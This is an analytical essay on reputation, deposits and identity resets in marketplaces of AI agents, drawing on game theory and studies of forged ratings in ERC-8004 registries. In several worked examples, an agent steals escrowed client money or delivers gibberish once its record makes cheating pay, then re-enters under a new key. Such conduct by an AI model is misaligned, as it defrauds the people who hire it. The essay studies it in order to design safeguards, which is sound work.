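All these tests also describe a service only during the period in which someone ran them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a service that passes today may use another model tomorrow. A watchtower could repeat the tests at random times and spread the cost among many buyers.

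### What agents say about themselves

Hu and colleagues also doubt that an agent has any stable self behind its instructions. Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested part of this idea in *Identity Is More Than Recall*. They wrote 16 fictional identities, each with a name, a predecessor, a mission and a set of values, and stored them in files that the agent's software loaded at the start of every conversation. They installed each identity on three OpenAI models and ran 32 test conversations with each of the 48 combinations.

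The agents correctly named their predecessor in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but mentioned it in only one when asked to introduce themselves and say where they came from. Much of this gap came from the wording of the question. In a follow-up with eight identities, no agent gave all three of its name, its predecessor and what it called its human partner in a general introduction. Seven of the eight did when the question asked for each item.

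The files preserved the facts from one conversation to the next, but the agents didn't always use them. The agents also varied in how well they applied their stated values and habits to new decisions. In tests on the same eight identities, the three models scored about 56, 57 and 80 per cent. Another AI model graded these answers, and a different grader's overall marks were 12.5 percentage points lower, so the figures are rough.

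The differences between models support Hu and colleagues' view that an identity file doesn't determine an agent's behaviour. But Zhao and Zhao set up each model separately instead of moving a working agent from one model to another, so they didn't measure the effect of an update. Their tests also provide little evidence about the quality of an agent's work. A translation agent can describe itself differently every day and still get 98 manuals in 100 right, and the furniture maker needs to know that success rate.

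### How much of the old record should survive an update

Suppose version 1 of agent 731 did 980 of 1,000 jobs well. The operator installs version 2, which does 12 of its first 20 jobs well. A scoring rule could combine the two records as follows, where w is the weight given to version 1:

score = (980w + 12) ÷ (1,000w + 20)

If the old record counts in full (w = 1), the score is 992/1,020, or 97.3 per cent. If it counts at one-tenth weight (w = 0.1), the score is 110/120, or 91.7 per cent. If it doesn't count (w = 0), the score is 12/20, or 60 per cent.

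Full carry-over hides the decline for a long time. If version 2 kept succeeding 60 per cent of the time, the combined score would not fall below 90 per cent until it had done about 267 jobs and failed more than 100 of them. If the earlier record were given a weight of one-tenth, the score would fall below 90 per cent after about 27 jobs.

Restarting the record from zero with each new version exposes the decline at once but creates other problems. An honest operator with a record of 1,000 jobs might put off a security fix that would erase it, and a dishonest operator with a bad record would welcome an update for the same reason. The table adds a seller whose first version did only 600 of 1,000 jobs well and whose second has done 19 of 20 well.

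| Weight on version 1's record | Good version 1, poor version 2 | Poor version 1, good version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.3% | 60.7% |
| One-tenth | 91.7% | 65.8% |
| None | 60% | 95% |

The 95 per cent may reflect a real improvement, or the operator may have changed one comma in the instructions and then done 20 easy jobs for friends. Hu and colleagues propose resetting an agent's reputation after any change, but unless the new evaluation is strict, an operator could use the reset to erase 400 failures without even creating a new key.

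Giving an agent's old record less weight is a reasonable compromise. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, does something similar when an agent has been inactive, shrinking its counts of good and bad results by the same proportion. This preserves the average but makes it less certain. If the counts are cut to a tenth, 980 good jobs and 20 bad ones become 98 and 2. The success rate is still 98 per cent, but new jobs change it about ten times as fast.

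How much weight to give the record from before an update depends on what changed. A registry might keep nearly all of the weight after a typo is fixed but very little after a switch to a new model. Registries could estimate these weights from their own data by checking how well sellers' results before each kind of update predicted their results afterwards.

Buyers can also avoid part of the trade-off by comparing the two versions' results before combining them. If version 2 were as good as version 1, it would fail eight or more of 20 jobs by chance only about once in 400 million times. Two failures in the first five jobs would already be suspicious, because version 1 would fail two or more jobs out of five only once in 260 times. Software could compare the results after every job and drop the old record once the new results no longer fit it.

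Smaller declines are harder to spot. If the true success rate fell from 98 to 95 per cent, version 2 would fail about once in its first 20 jobs, but version 1 would also have failed at least once in a third of such runs. Testing both versions on the same private set of manuals would be a better way to detect changes of this size, and would show the difference before customers are affected.

The operator's record should keep every result, whichever weight applies to the configuration. Buyers of version 2 may not care that version 1 confused "tighten" with "loosen", but they should know that the company sold 400 bad translations before fixing the error.

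### Which parts of the argument hold up

Hu and colleagues are right that a score attached only to a key can't show what software is using the key. Open registries have this weakness today, since an operator can change everything about an agent and keep its rating. Hu and colleagues also describe config-swap laundering convincingly, and output tests would catch only some of it.

Hu and colleagues go too far in concluding that reputation is "structurally inapplicable". They cite an experiment in which a reputation system worked among simulated agents, and attribute its success to stable identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. But those conditions depend partly on how a market is built. Version hashes can make changes visible, and deposits or legal identities can make it expensive to adopt a new name. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make swarms of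 fake identities unprofitable, though they call this economic regulation instead of reputation, a distinction that will matter little to customers who want their work done properly.

The argument about punishment is weaker still for agents with identifiable operators. Losing money can deter an operator whether or not the model itself can respond to sanctions. Hu and colleagues say companies can have reputations without bodies because shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. The same is true of a translation agent whose owners lose customers when its record goes bad. Their objection still applies to agents that nobody owns, but a buyer can refuse to hire those or demand a deposit first.

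The hardest case for defenders of reputation is an agent that changes its behaviour without changing its software. Suppose an agent translates 1,000 leaflets honestly at $2 each, then takes $20,000 in advance for a technical catalogue and delivers gibberish. Its version hash would stay the same, remote attestation would report the right program, and every earlier receipt would be genuine. Human fraudsters do this too, but an agent can build the honest record in an afternoon. Buyers can protect themselves by giving little weight to an agent's record on jobs much smaller than their own and by paying for large jobs in stages.

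## Can an agent be stopped from discarding a bad record?

On an open network, nobody can stop an operator from generating a new key. An operator that takes $20,000 in advance for a catalogue and delivers gibberish can be trading again under a new key within the hour. A market can only make a new name worth less than an old one with an honest record. Buyers can do this without new technology by treating all newcomers badly. This distrust also harms honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* that it is unavoidable when names are free.

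### Why honest newcomers pay

The proof uses a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Cheating therefore earns a player 1 point more than cooperating in that round, whatever the other player does. After each round, a fixed share of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the full history attached to every name.

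When names are permanent, a simple rule sustains cooperation: cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperate with everyone else. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 point and then loses 2. If new names are free, the rule fails because an offender can return under a new name, and everyone cooperates with it as a newcomer.

Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end all trade. In a large market, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

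A sturdier rule is one that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. Suppose 10 per cent of players leave after each round. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 point and, if it is among the 90 per cent who stay, returns under a new name. Nine times in ten it then meets an established player, and each time that player cheats it, it ends up 2 points worse off than with cooperation. One time in ten it meets another newcomer, whom it could have cheated for an extra point under its old name. If q is the probability that established players cheat newcomers, a reset stops paying when

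0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1

which gives q ≈ 0.58. Established players have to cheat newcomers more than half the time.

This is wasteful, because the victim loses 2 points and the cheat gains only 1. The market loses a fraction α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring, where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 1 per cent if 2 per cent leave, 5 per cent if 10 per cent leave, and 11 per cent if 20 per cent leave.

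Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one that moves value from newcomers to established players. Any stable arrangement has to leave established players enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again, and this transfer creates that gap with the least waste.

Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, reached a compatible result for networks whose users share resources directly. Penalising all newcomers hurt performance badly only when turnover was high. Turnover among agents could be very high, and it would be even higher if a market treated every software update as a new seller.

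In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers are usually milder than outright cheating. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first. A new translation agent might have to accept a lower price, or wait for payment until its work has been checked.

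### What people did with a reset button

*Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tested the theory on 288 students. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer with 10 units of money could send some of it to a seller. The experimenter tripled the amount, the seller returned as much as they liked, and the buyer rated the seller. Some sellers kept their ratings throughout, while others could erase them before the next buyer looked. A third group traded without ratings. New people joined during the experiment, so a buyer who met an unrated seller couldn't tell whether that seller was new or had erased their ratings.

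| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount buyers sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return on what they sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |

Erasable ratings seem to have been better than none, though the evidence is weak. The evidence for a difference between permanent and erasable ratings is somewhat stronger, but chance alone would produce a difference this large in the amounts sent about one time in eleven.

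Sellers who could reset did so in 28 per cent of rounds. In 63 per cent of those cases, the seller had exactly one more bad rating than good ones. Buyers sent such sellers 3.29 on average and newcomers 4.88, so these sellers could expect to receive more after a reset. In the theory, distrust of newcomers deters resets only if newcomers do no better than the worst established sellers. These buyers distrusted newcomers too little to meet that condition, and sellers who exploited buyers and reset earned more than those who shared fairly.

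Being able to erase single ratings may do more damage than being able to restart. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models sellers who can remove a bad review, for instance by bribing the customer, and keep the rest. Pei proves that sellers who expect to stay in such a market for long enough will almost never do good work. A seller can always keep its record as it is by erasing today's result, so a bad job never lowers its future income. It has a reason to do a good job only while that would improve its record, and it loses that reason once the record is as good as it can get.

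The result depends on buyers not knowing how many jobs a seller has done. Numbered receipts would show this, and ERC-8004 helps a little by leaving revoked ratings visible.

### When a good name makes cheating more tempting

Every round of Friedman and Resnick's game has the same stakes, but a good record usually brings an agent bigger jobs, which give it more to steal. Gatta and colleagues include this effect in their model, which uses the quantities below. The last column gives the values for a worked example.

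| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Reputation level, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| M | Depth of the record behind it, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| v(F, M) | Business that clients entrust to the agent in one period | √(F × M), at most 1 |
| θ | Share of that business the agent could steal | 0.7 |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of the business | 0.06 |
| β | Patience: the value today of $1 one period from now | 0.9 |
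| κR | Cost of re-entering the market after cheating | 0.05 |
| κS | Deposit, as a share of the business | 0, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| a | Cost of tying up $1 of deposit for one period | 0.05 |

In each period, the agent either works honestly, choosing how much effort to put in, or steals what it can and starts again with a poor reputation. The choice is easiest to analyse if reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant. Honest work then earns fv every period, which is worth fv/(1 − β) today, while theft earns θv once.

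One more unit of business therefore adds θ to the proceeds of theft and f/(1 − β) to the value of staying honest. With no deposit, temptation grows with reputation whenever

θ(1 − β) > f

In the example, the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.06, so a better reputation makes the agent harder to trust. But an agent with a growing temptation to cheat may still be honest, because it would also have to pay to re-enter the market and rebuild its business.

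Gatta and colleagues proved that the result also holds when reputation changes slowly. They then solved the full model on a computer. When each new rating moved the agent's score a thousandth of the way toward that rating, the formula closely matched the computed boundary between honesty and cheating. At a tenth and a fifth, it matched less closely, and in places the temptation to cheat no longer rose with reputation.

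### The example in dollars

Suppose an agent buys translations for clients and holds their money until the jobs are done. At the top of the market, it handles $100,000 per period and earns a 6 per cent fee, or $6,000. If the agent values income one period away at 0.9 times income now, an endless stream of these fees is worth $60,000 today.

If it steals instead, it gets $70,000. It then pays $5,000 to re-enter and starts again with $1,000 of business per period, earning $60 in fees each period. Those fees start one period from now and are worth $540 today. Cheating is therefore worth $65,540, and the agent cheats.

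If v is the agent's volume of business as a share of the maximum, cheating is worth 0.7v − 0.05 + 0.0054 and honesty is worth 0.6v. Cheating is worth more when 0.1v is more than 0.0446, so the agent turns dishonest once its volume passes about 45 per cent of the maximum. With a reputation level of 0.9, it can reach that volume with a short history, at a record depth of only 0.22.

Slashing means taking the deposit, or stake, of an agent that cheats. With a 10 per cent deposit, an agent at full volume locks up $10,000, which costs it $500 per period if capital costs 5 per cent. Honest work is then worth $55,000 and cheating $55,495.

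| Deposit | Business above which cheating pays | Value of honesty at full volume | Value of cheating at full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $44,600 | $60,000 | $65,540 |
| 10% | $90,100 | $55,000 | $55,495 |
| 20% | Cheating never pays | $50,000 | $45,450 |

Gatta and colleagues set the cost of tying up money at 3 per cent per period in several of their plots. At that rate, a 10 per cent deposit is enough to prevent cheating at any volume.

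These thresholds are very sensitive to the inputs. Raising patience from 0.90 to 0.91 would make the agent honest at every volume with no deposit. If re-entry were free, the agent would cheat at every volume even with a 20 per cent deposit, because it could keep coming back to steal the small amounts that clients entrust to newcomers. The example also leaves out the cost of doing good work, and including it would make honesty less attractive.

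The re-entry cost is the most doubtful input for agents. Gatta and colleagues include in it both the technical cost of a new identity and the trouble of rebuilding a business. A new blockchain key costs almost nothing, so most of the $5,000 would have to come from buyers' suspicion of newcomers or from a fee.

An operator's patience depends partly on how quickly word of a fraud spreads. An agent can keep collecting money until other clients hear about the fraud, so it makes sense to treat that delay as one period. Clients notice missing money quickly, but they may take ten months to notice bad Polish in a furniture manual. An operator that values next month's money at 99 per cent of this month's is fairly patient, but over a ten-month period that figure falls to about 90 per cent (0.99^10).

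### Penalties that leave the old name in use

Restarting under a new name may hurt an agent more than a bad review under the old one. An agent that has done 300 jobs, all of them good, scores 99.7 per cent under the simple Beta rule. If it then steals one client's money and gets one bad review, its score falls only to 99.3 per cent, so it keeps the money and nearly all of its future business.

Gatta and colleagues compare two possible consequences of theft. Either the agent keeps its name and the depth of its record and only its reputation level falls, or it has to start again from almost nothing. They proved that, for a given value of future business, theft is more attractive to an agent when more of its reputation survives. When they solved the full model by computer, letting the value of future business adjust too, forced restarts generally left fewer situations in which cheating was worthwhile.

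Scoring rules should therefore not average a theft with 300 satisfactory jobs, as they might a late delivery. A registry or scoring service could mark proven fraud separately and advise buyers to avoid that identifier. The operator would then have to restart under a new one, which is the harshest penalty a market can impose on someone it knows only by a key. The mark would have to depend on solid evidence to guard against false accusations.

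### What deposits cost honest agents

An extra dollar of deposit costs a cheat one dollar, once. An honest agent keeps the dollar but pays to have it tied up in every period, for a total of a/(1 − β). In the example, this total is 50 cents, so the deposit hurts cheats more than honest agents. If the agent's patience, β, were 0.975, the total would be $2, and the deposit would hurt honest agents more.

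In that second case, a larger deposit can make theft relatively more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues proved that when reputation changes slowly, a larger deposit still doesn't turn any honest agent into a cheat, provided that tying up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. Agents patient enough to meet this condition already prefer honest work at high volumes. A market could, however, demand a deposit so large that honest work loses money. If the deposit were twice the size of the business and cost 4 per cent to tie up, an agent would spend 8 per cent of the value of the business to earn a 6 per cent fee. Gatta and colleagues leave this "over-staking" for later research, but they think it could increase cheating.

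Deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, raising the deposit never makes an agent that always stays honest work harder, and may make it work less hard. The agent works to improve its reputation and attract more business, but each extra dollar of business now requires a larger deposit, so effort brings less reward. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a market should demand the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and they suggest holding it in assets that earn interest or have few other uses.

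The 20 per cent deposit works only because the agent also cares about its future business. A designer who doesn't want to rely on that could use another of the paper's formulas, which compares the proceeds of theft with a single period's honest income. In the example, this gives a deposit of about 62 per cent. Relying on the agent's patience cuts the deposit by two-thirds, but nobody can observe how patient an operator is.

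### Misconduct that nobody notices

The model assumes that an agent loses its deposit and its reputation every time it steals. If clients detected only half of all thefts, then at full volume with a 20 per cent deposit, one theft followed by honest work would be worth about $80,000, compared with $50,000 for staying honest throughout. Clients would have to detect more than 93 per cent of thefts for honesty to pay better.

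The model therefore applies better to stolen money than to poor work. If $70,000 disappears from clients' accounts, somebody will complain. A seller that skips the proofreading may never face a complaint, and its customers may not agree on whether the result is bad. Somebody also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. Friedman and Resnick point out that deposits, unlike entry fees, need an authority that can rule on misconduct. The evaluator in an ERC-8183 escrow could play that role for individual jobs.

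The model also assumes that an agent compares the value of honesty and theft over an endless future and picks the larger. This describes a shrewd operator fairly well, but it may not describe a language model, whose response to penalties has to be tested by experiment. An operator planning to close next month won't behave as the model predicts. And because the model covers a single agent with accurate ratings, it leaves out operators that run several agents at once and reviewers with their own interests.

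### Whom each remedy keeps out

Once-only identifiers would remove the need for most of these penalties, but some honest operators can't get one and others won't want one. For operators without one, a market can combine entry fees, probation, deposits and limits that rise with experience.

If a seller takes payment in advance for twenty manuals at $200 each, and honest work costs it $120 per manual, it earns an extra $2,400 by sending gibberish. If we ignore the value of its old record, an entry fee would have to be at least $2,400 to deter it. An honest seller would have to pay that fee, equal to its profit on 30 manuals, before its first order arrived.

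Entry fees also work poorly when operators differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters only a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. With 10 per cent of players leaving each round, a fee would have to be about 111 points to stop the rich from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points before leaving, so the fee would keep out every poor player. Sharing the fees among all participants would return the money on average, but players who leave early would still lose out, and some would stay only to collect their share.

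Probation requires no cash. To impose the same $2,400 penalty, buyers could expect newcomers to do their first 30 manuals at cost. This bars nobody, but an honest newcomer with rent to pay may run out of money before finishing them. Wibral's results also suggest that buyers left to themselves will be too lenient, so a marketplace or scoring service might have to set the terms.

Limiting a newcomer's orders reduces the amount at stake. If it can hold only one prepaid order at a time, cheating earns it an extra $120 instead of $2,400, and two manuals at cost are enough to make a restart unprofitable. But the newcomer can't take a large job, even if it is the best seller available. Friedman and Resnick point out that starting small wastes more than charging dues, because nobody benefits from the trades it prevents.

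*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) limits AI agents by giving each certification tier a budget ceiling. Agents could also post computing credits as a deposit and forfeit them if they lost their tier or broke a contract, though the proposal leaves the details of enforcement to later work.

| Remedy | Whom it shuts out or holds back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Operators with little cash, and those who want only a few jobs | A fee that honest newcomers can afford won't deter a rich cheat |
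| Probation | Newcomers who need to earn a profit immediately | Costly for the whole market when turnover is high |
| Deposit | Operators who can't lock up money or must borrow it at high rates | Somebody has to prove and judge misconduct |
| Rising limits | Good newcomers who want large jobs, and buyers who would hire them | An operator can multiply its limit by using many names |

Splitting a business across many agents can get around a limit on each agent, but it doesn't reduce a proportional deposit. An operator with 100 agents, each limited to $200 of prepaid work, can still steal $20,000. With proportional deposits, an operator whose 100 agents handle $1,000 each must lock up as much in total as one whose single agent handles $100,000. Limits also need to rise with time or money earned, not with the number of jobs.

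Probation and rising limits work only if a newcomer is recognizable as one. An operator that can invent 300 good jobs for its new key escapes both. A deposit would still put the operator's money at risk, but buyers who believe the invented record may see no reason to ask for one.

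## What deployed registries show about forged feedback

Anyone with a wallet can rate an agent in the ERC-8004 registries, and posting a review costs almost nothing. The most detailed study of these registries is *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which Xihan Xiong and colleagues published in June 2026 and later revised. They collected every registration and rating from launch to 13 May 2026 on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (which has close ties to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance) and Base (a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum).

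| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

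### Most listings offer nothing to hire

Few of the 173,473 registered agents gave a buyer usable information. Some 53 per cent of agents on Ethereum and 37 per cent on Base had no link to a registration file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but many of the files were copies. The same description of a trading agent appeared in the listings of 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain.

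The shares of agents with a valid file and a declared service are approximate. Xiong and colleagues rejected any file whose "type" field didn't exactly match the standard's wording. This excluded a quarter of the agents on Base, some of which may work. The shares could also be too high, because an agent can declare a service that no longer responds.

Bulk registration can also be innocent. An account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, as a company might when setting up accounts for its customers. The empty listings still make the number of registered agents a poor measure of the market's size.

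### Stars, percentages and dollars in one field

Because reviewers choose what a rating measures, the registries mix star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no answers and dollars. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. These are easy to spot and make up only 0.6 per cent of the chain's ratings. Numbers that look like ordinary scores cause more trouble. If one reviewer gives an agent 95 out of 100 for quality and another records a 1 to confirm that it is reachable, the agent's average score is 48.

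Counting only ratings with the same tag doesn't fully solve the problem, because reviewers don't always use a tag in the same way. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were apparently rating out of five stars and others out of 100 points, so a buyer couldn't be sure whether a 4 was good or terrible.

Another problem is that a higher number doesn't always mean better performance. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* counts response time towards an agent's score, and reviewers who follow SATI's guide record it in milliseconds. They would give an agent that answers in 90 milliseconds a higher number than one that answers in 20, so the slower agent would seem to gain. Inconsistent scales may also help explain why agents' scores on different chains don't correlate.

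### How one rating can move an average

The contract accepts values as large as 10 to the power of 38, positive or negative. Anyone who wants to move an unfiltered average can calculate the single rating that will do it. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating that moves the average to a target t is

v = (n + 1)t − nm

Suppose a translation seller has 40 honest ratings, all between 80 and 89, with an average of 85, and wants to raise that average to 90. One more rating of 290 would do it (41 × 90 − 40 × 85). The same formula works for sabotage. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

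The version of the standard on Ethereum's site in October 2025 limited scores to between 0 and 100, which would have blocked both attacks. The designers later removed the limit so that reviewers could record other measures, such as revenue.

With a cap of 100, the forger has to post several top ratings instead. The number needed is

k = n(t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

For the translation seller, k is 40 × 5 ÷ 10 = 20. Twenty ratings would cost about 5 cents on Base or $1.10 on Ethereum. Sabotage also becomes harder, since pulling the most-rated agent's score below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero, which would cost 46 cents on Base.

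Most agents have far fewer ratings than either of these. An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs only one perfect score to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect score was enough for the median rated agent on every chain to reach 90, so the median cost of doing so was the price of a single rating, between $0.0027 and $0.055.

A median, the middle value of the ordered ratings, resists extreme values because a rating of 290 counts no more than a rating of 100. To raise the translation seller's median to 90, a forger would need 40 fake ratings, as many as there are honest ones, compared with 20 under a capped average. Those ratings would still cost only 11 cents on Base, where one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median therefore also needs a limit on how many ratings each reviewer can contribute, and preferably on how many wallets one person can use.

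The study compares these costs with the money that agents handle. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, median receipts were 70 cents, which is 259 times the cost of a rating but still little to steal. These agents may have received more, because the attribution left out payments to shared wallets and through escrow. However, a forger gains only the extra business that a better score brings, which the study doesn't measure.

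### Reviews without a visible purchase

Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On Base, only 0.6 per cent cited a payment.

Honest customers might not bother to attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The test is lenient in counting a payment to any agent, but it misses customers who paid by ordinary transfer, used another wallet or tried a free service. It rules out an x402 payment from the reviewer's own wallet for nearly all of the ratings, but it can't show that the reviewers never used the agents.

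### Grouping reviewers by who funded their wallets

A new wallet can't post a rating until somebody sends it some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee. That first transfer is public and permanent. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped and flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source. If the same address had funded wallets on more than one chain, they merged the groups from those chains.

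They then recalculated agents' scores without the flagged reviewers. In the last row, a fall means the flagged ratings had been raising the scores.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median score change for agents that kept some ratings | Fell 11.0 points | Rose 9.1 points | Rose 0.2 points |

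On Ethereum, the flagged ratings look like bought praise. The flagged reviewers rated 81 per cent of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service, but only 9 per cent of those with no file, so they seem to have concentrated on agents that a buyer might hire. Removing their ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents that had a service and still had ratings left.

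The ratings on the other two chains are harder to explain as self-promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three-quarters of the chain's total, and posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Ordinary customers don't behave like that. But 73 per cent of these wallets' ratings were exactly 70 out of 100, and a seller who could buy any score would have little reason to choose 70.

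Some of these groups may be automated testing services, since a service that checks thousands of agents from several wallets would also post many similar ratings with the same tags. Shared funding and repetitive scores can show that one controller is behind many reviewers, but not whether that controller is lying. A buyer should count those reviewers as one source either way.

The score changes are less reliable than the other figures because they average ratings that may use different scales, and they cover only agents that kept some ratings. Another version of the paper reports a 9-point rise on Base instead of 0.2, so the Base result seems to depend heavily on details of the method.

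### The problem of exchange wallets

Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange such as Coinbase or Binance, which sends withdrawals to huge numbers of customers from the same few wallets. If the furniture maker and a stranger both received their first funds from the same exchange wallet, the method would group them together. Tracing each funder's own funder makes this worse, because anyone who received money from an exchange customer could end up in the group too.

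Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as first funders because many unrelated people use them. They describe no similar step for exchanges, whose wallets are usually ordinary accounts and so would pass this filter. They call the groups "candidate" coordinated campaigns, which is more cautious than their statements that most reviewers showed Sybil behaviour.

The paper's payment data give another reason for caution. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the 770 ratings with a payment reference were flagged, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. The researchers conclude that a claimed payment does not show whether a rating is genuine, because reviewers can write anything in that field. But they traced the references in 669 ratings to actual payments, 668 of which went to the same escrow contract. At least 612 of the flagged ratings therefore cited a payment that took place.

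Some of those reviewers may have paid themselves, or copied the reference from a stranger's payment. Or a marketplace may have set up and funded wallets for its real customers, which would give them all the same first funder. Knowing who controlled the wallets would show which explanation is right, but the blockchain doesn't record that.

The method also misses some coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Every wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. This is among the clearest signs of manipulation in the study, but the main count left out the wallets' shared funder because it excludes smart contracts.

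The flagged shares could therefore be too high or too low. A useful next step would be to recount without known exchange wallets. The wallets on BNB Smart Chain that averaged more than 1,000 ratings each would look suspicious wherever their money came from, but the 90.6 per cent figure for reviewers on Base might change a lot.

### Other counts of the same registries

Studies of Ethereum alone also found little activity. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found that, of the first 10,000 agents registered there, only 67 listed a service and 628 had a rating. A single reviewer wrote 65.8 per cent of the ratings. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that 95 per cent of Ethereum's agents had no reviewer by 9 June and that agents rarely rated one another. A contributor to the discussion that followed noted that agents may deal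 with and judge each other elsewhere, leaving no trace on the blockchain.

By August, the registries had grown to 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 chains (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy*). BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the agents but 2 per cent of the ratings, while Base had 79 per cent of the ratings.

Much of the growth on Base may come from one agent. TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* reports that on 28 July one agent had 280,882 of the chain's 374,082 ratings. That agent's ratings came from 62 addresses, about 4,500 each, and the same addresses added another 3,309 within a day. TrustAgent sells trust scores, so it benefits if people distrust the raw ratings, but it published its data and the program that collected them.

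TrustAgent also tested 150 agents chosen without regard to how many ratings they had, and flagged only 8.8 per cent of their ratings. It attributes the gap between this figure and the earlier study's 92.6 per cent to a few agents with enormous numbers of ratings, which dominate a count of all ratings. That can't be the full explanation, because in May no agent had more than 1,552 ratings, and removing the flagged ones still left 86.8 per cent of rated agents on Base with no ratings. A more likely reason is that the two filters work differently. TrustAgent gives each funding source one vote. If it applies this rule to each agent separately, an agent with two reviewers from different sources would keep both, even if each source had also funded hundreds of other reviewers.

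The basic counts don't agree either. TrustAgent's total for July is 93,200 ratings excluding its most-rated agent, but the May study already had about 121,000 excluding its own. Jin and colleagues report 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain in August, less than half the number in May. Ratings can't be deleted, so at least one count must be incomplete or the studies must have used different counting rules. Because the data are public, such errors can be found if someone reconciles the counts.

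### Six recommendations

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard.

| Recommendation | How it would work | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A single test of whether an agent is live | Search tools would hide placeholders and give them no reputation | A working agent can still be dishonest |
| A list of approved tags | Each tag would have a unit, a range and a direction, and the contract would reject values outside the range | Reviewers can lie within the range |
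| A sturdier summary | The registry would use a median, or an average without the extremes, and limit each reviewer's influence | One person can use many wallets |
| Proof of an interaction | A rating would have to cite a payment or task, or the summary would count unsupported ratings separately | A seller can pay itself |
| Influence that costs money | Reviewers would risk a deposit, or count for more if they had paid more | Honest reviewers would bear the cost too |
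| A default filter for linked reviewers | The registry would cap each funding source or verified identity, and bar wallets linked to an agent's owner from rating it | Unrelated exchange customers may share a cap, while a forger can use several sources |

The list of tags looks like the easiest improvement, because it would make honest ratings comparable without requiring reviewers to prove anything. Some developers have already built their own fixes, but these only help buyers who use their software. Nuwa forces ratings into a range of 0 to 100 in its copy of the registry, and Helixa ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base.

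Requiring proof would be more controversial, since the standard's designers have already rejected compulsory proof of payment, partly because some services are free. Marking which ratings have evidence would keep free services in the system and let cautious buyers ignore ratings without it. The mark would be useful only if the contract checked that the reviewer's payment went to the agent being rated. Ramji and colleagues go further and build ratings from payments instead of reviews.

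The default filter could do harm if it treated all of an exchange's customers as a single reviewer. A thousand genuine customers might then have no more influence than a forger with one independently funded wallet. Any such filter would need an up-to-date list of exchange wallets and someone to decide which wallets belong on it.

### The designers' reply

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. In the revision, they accept that the proposers expected buyers to filter the ratings and never offered the raw average as a trust score.

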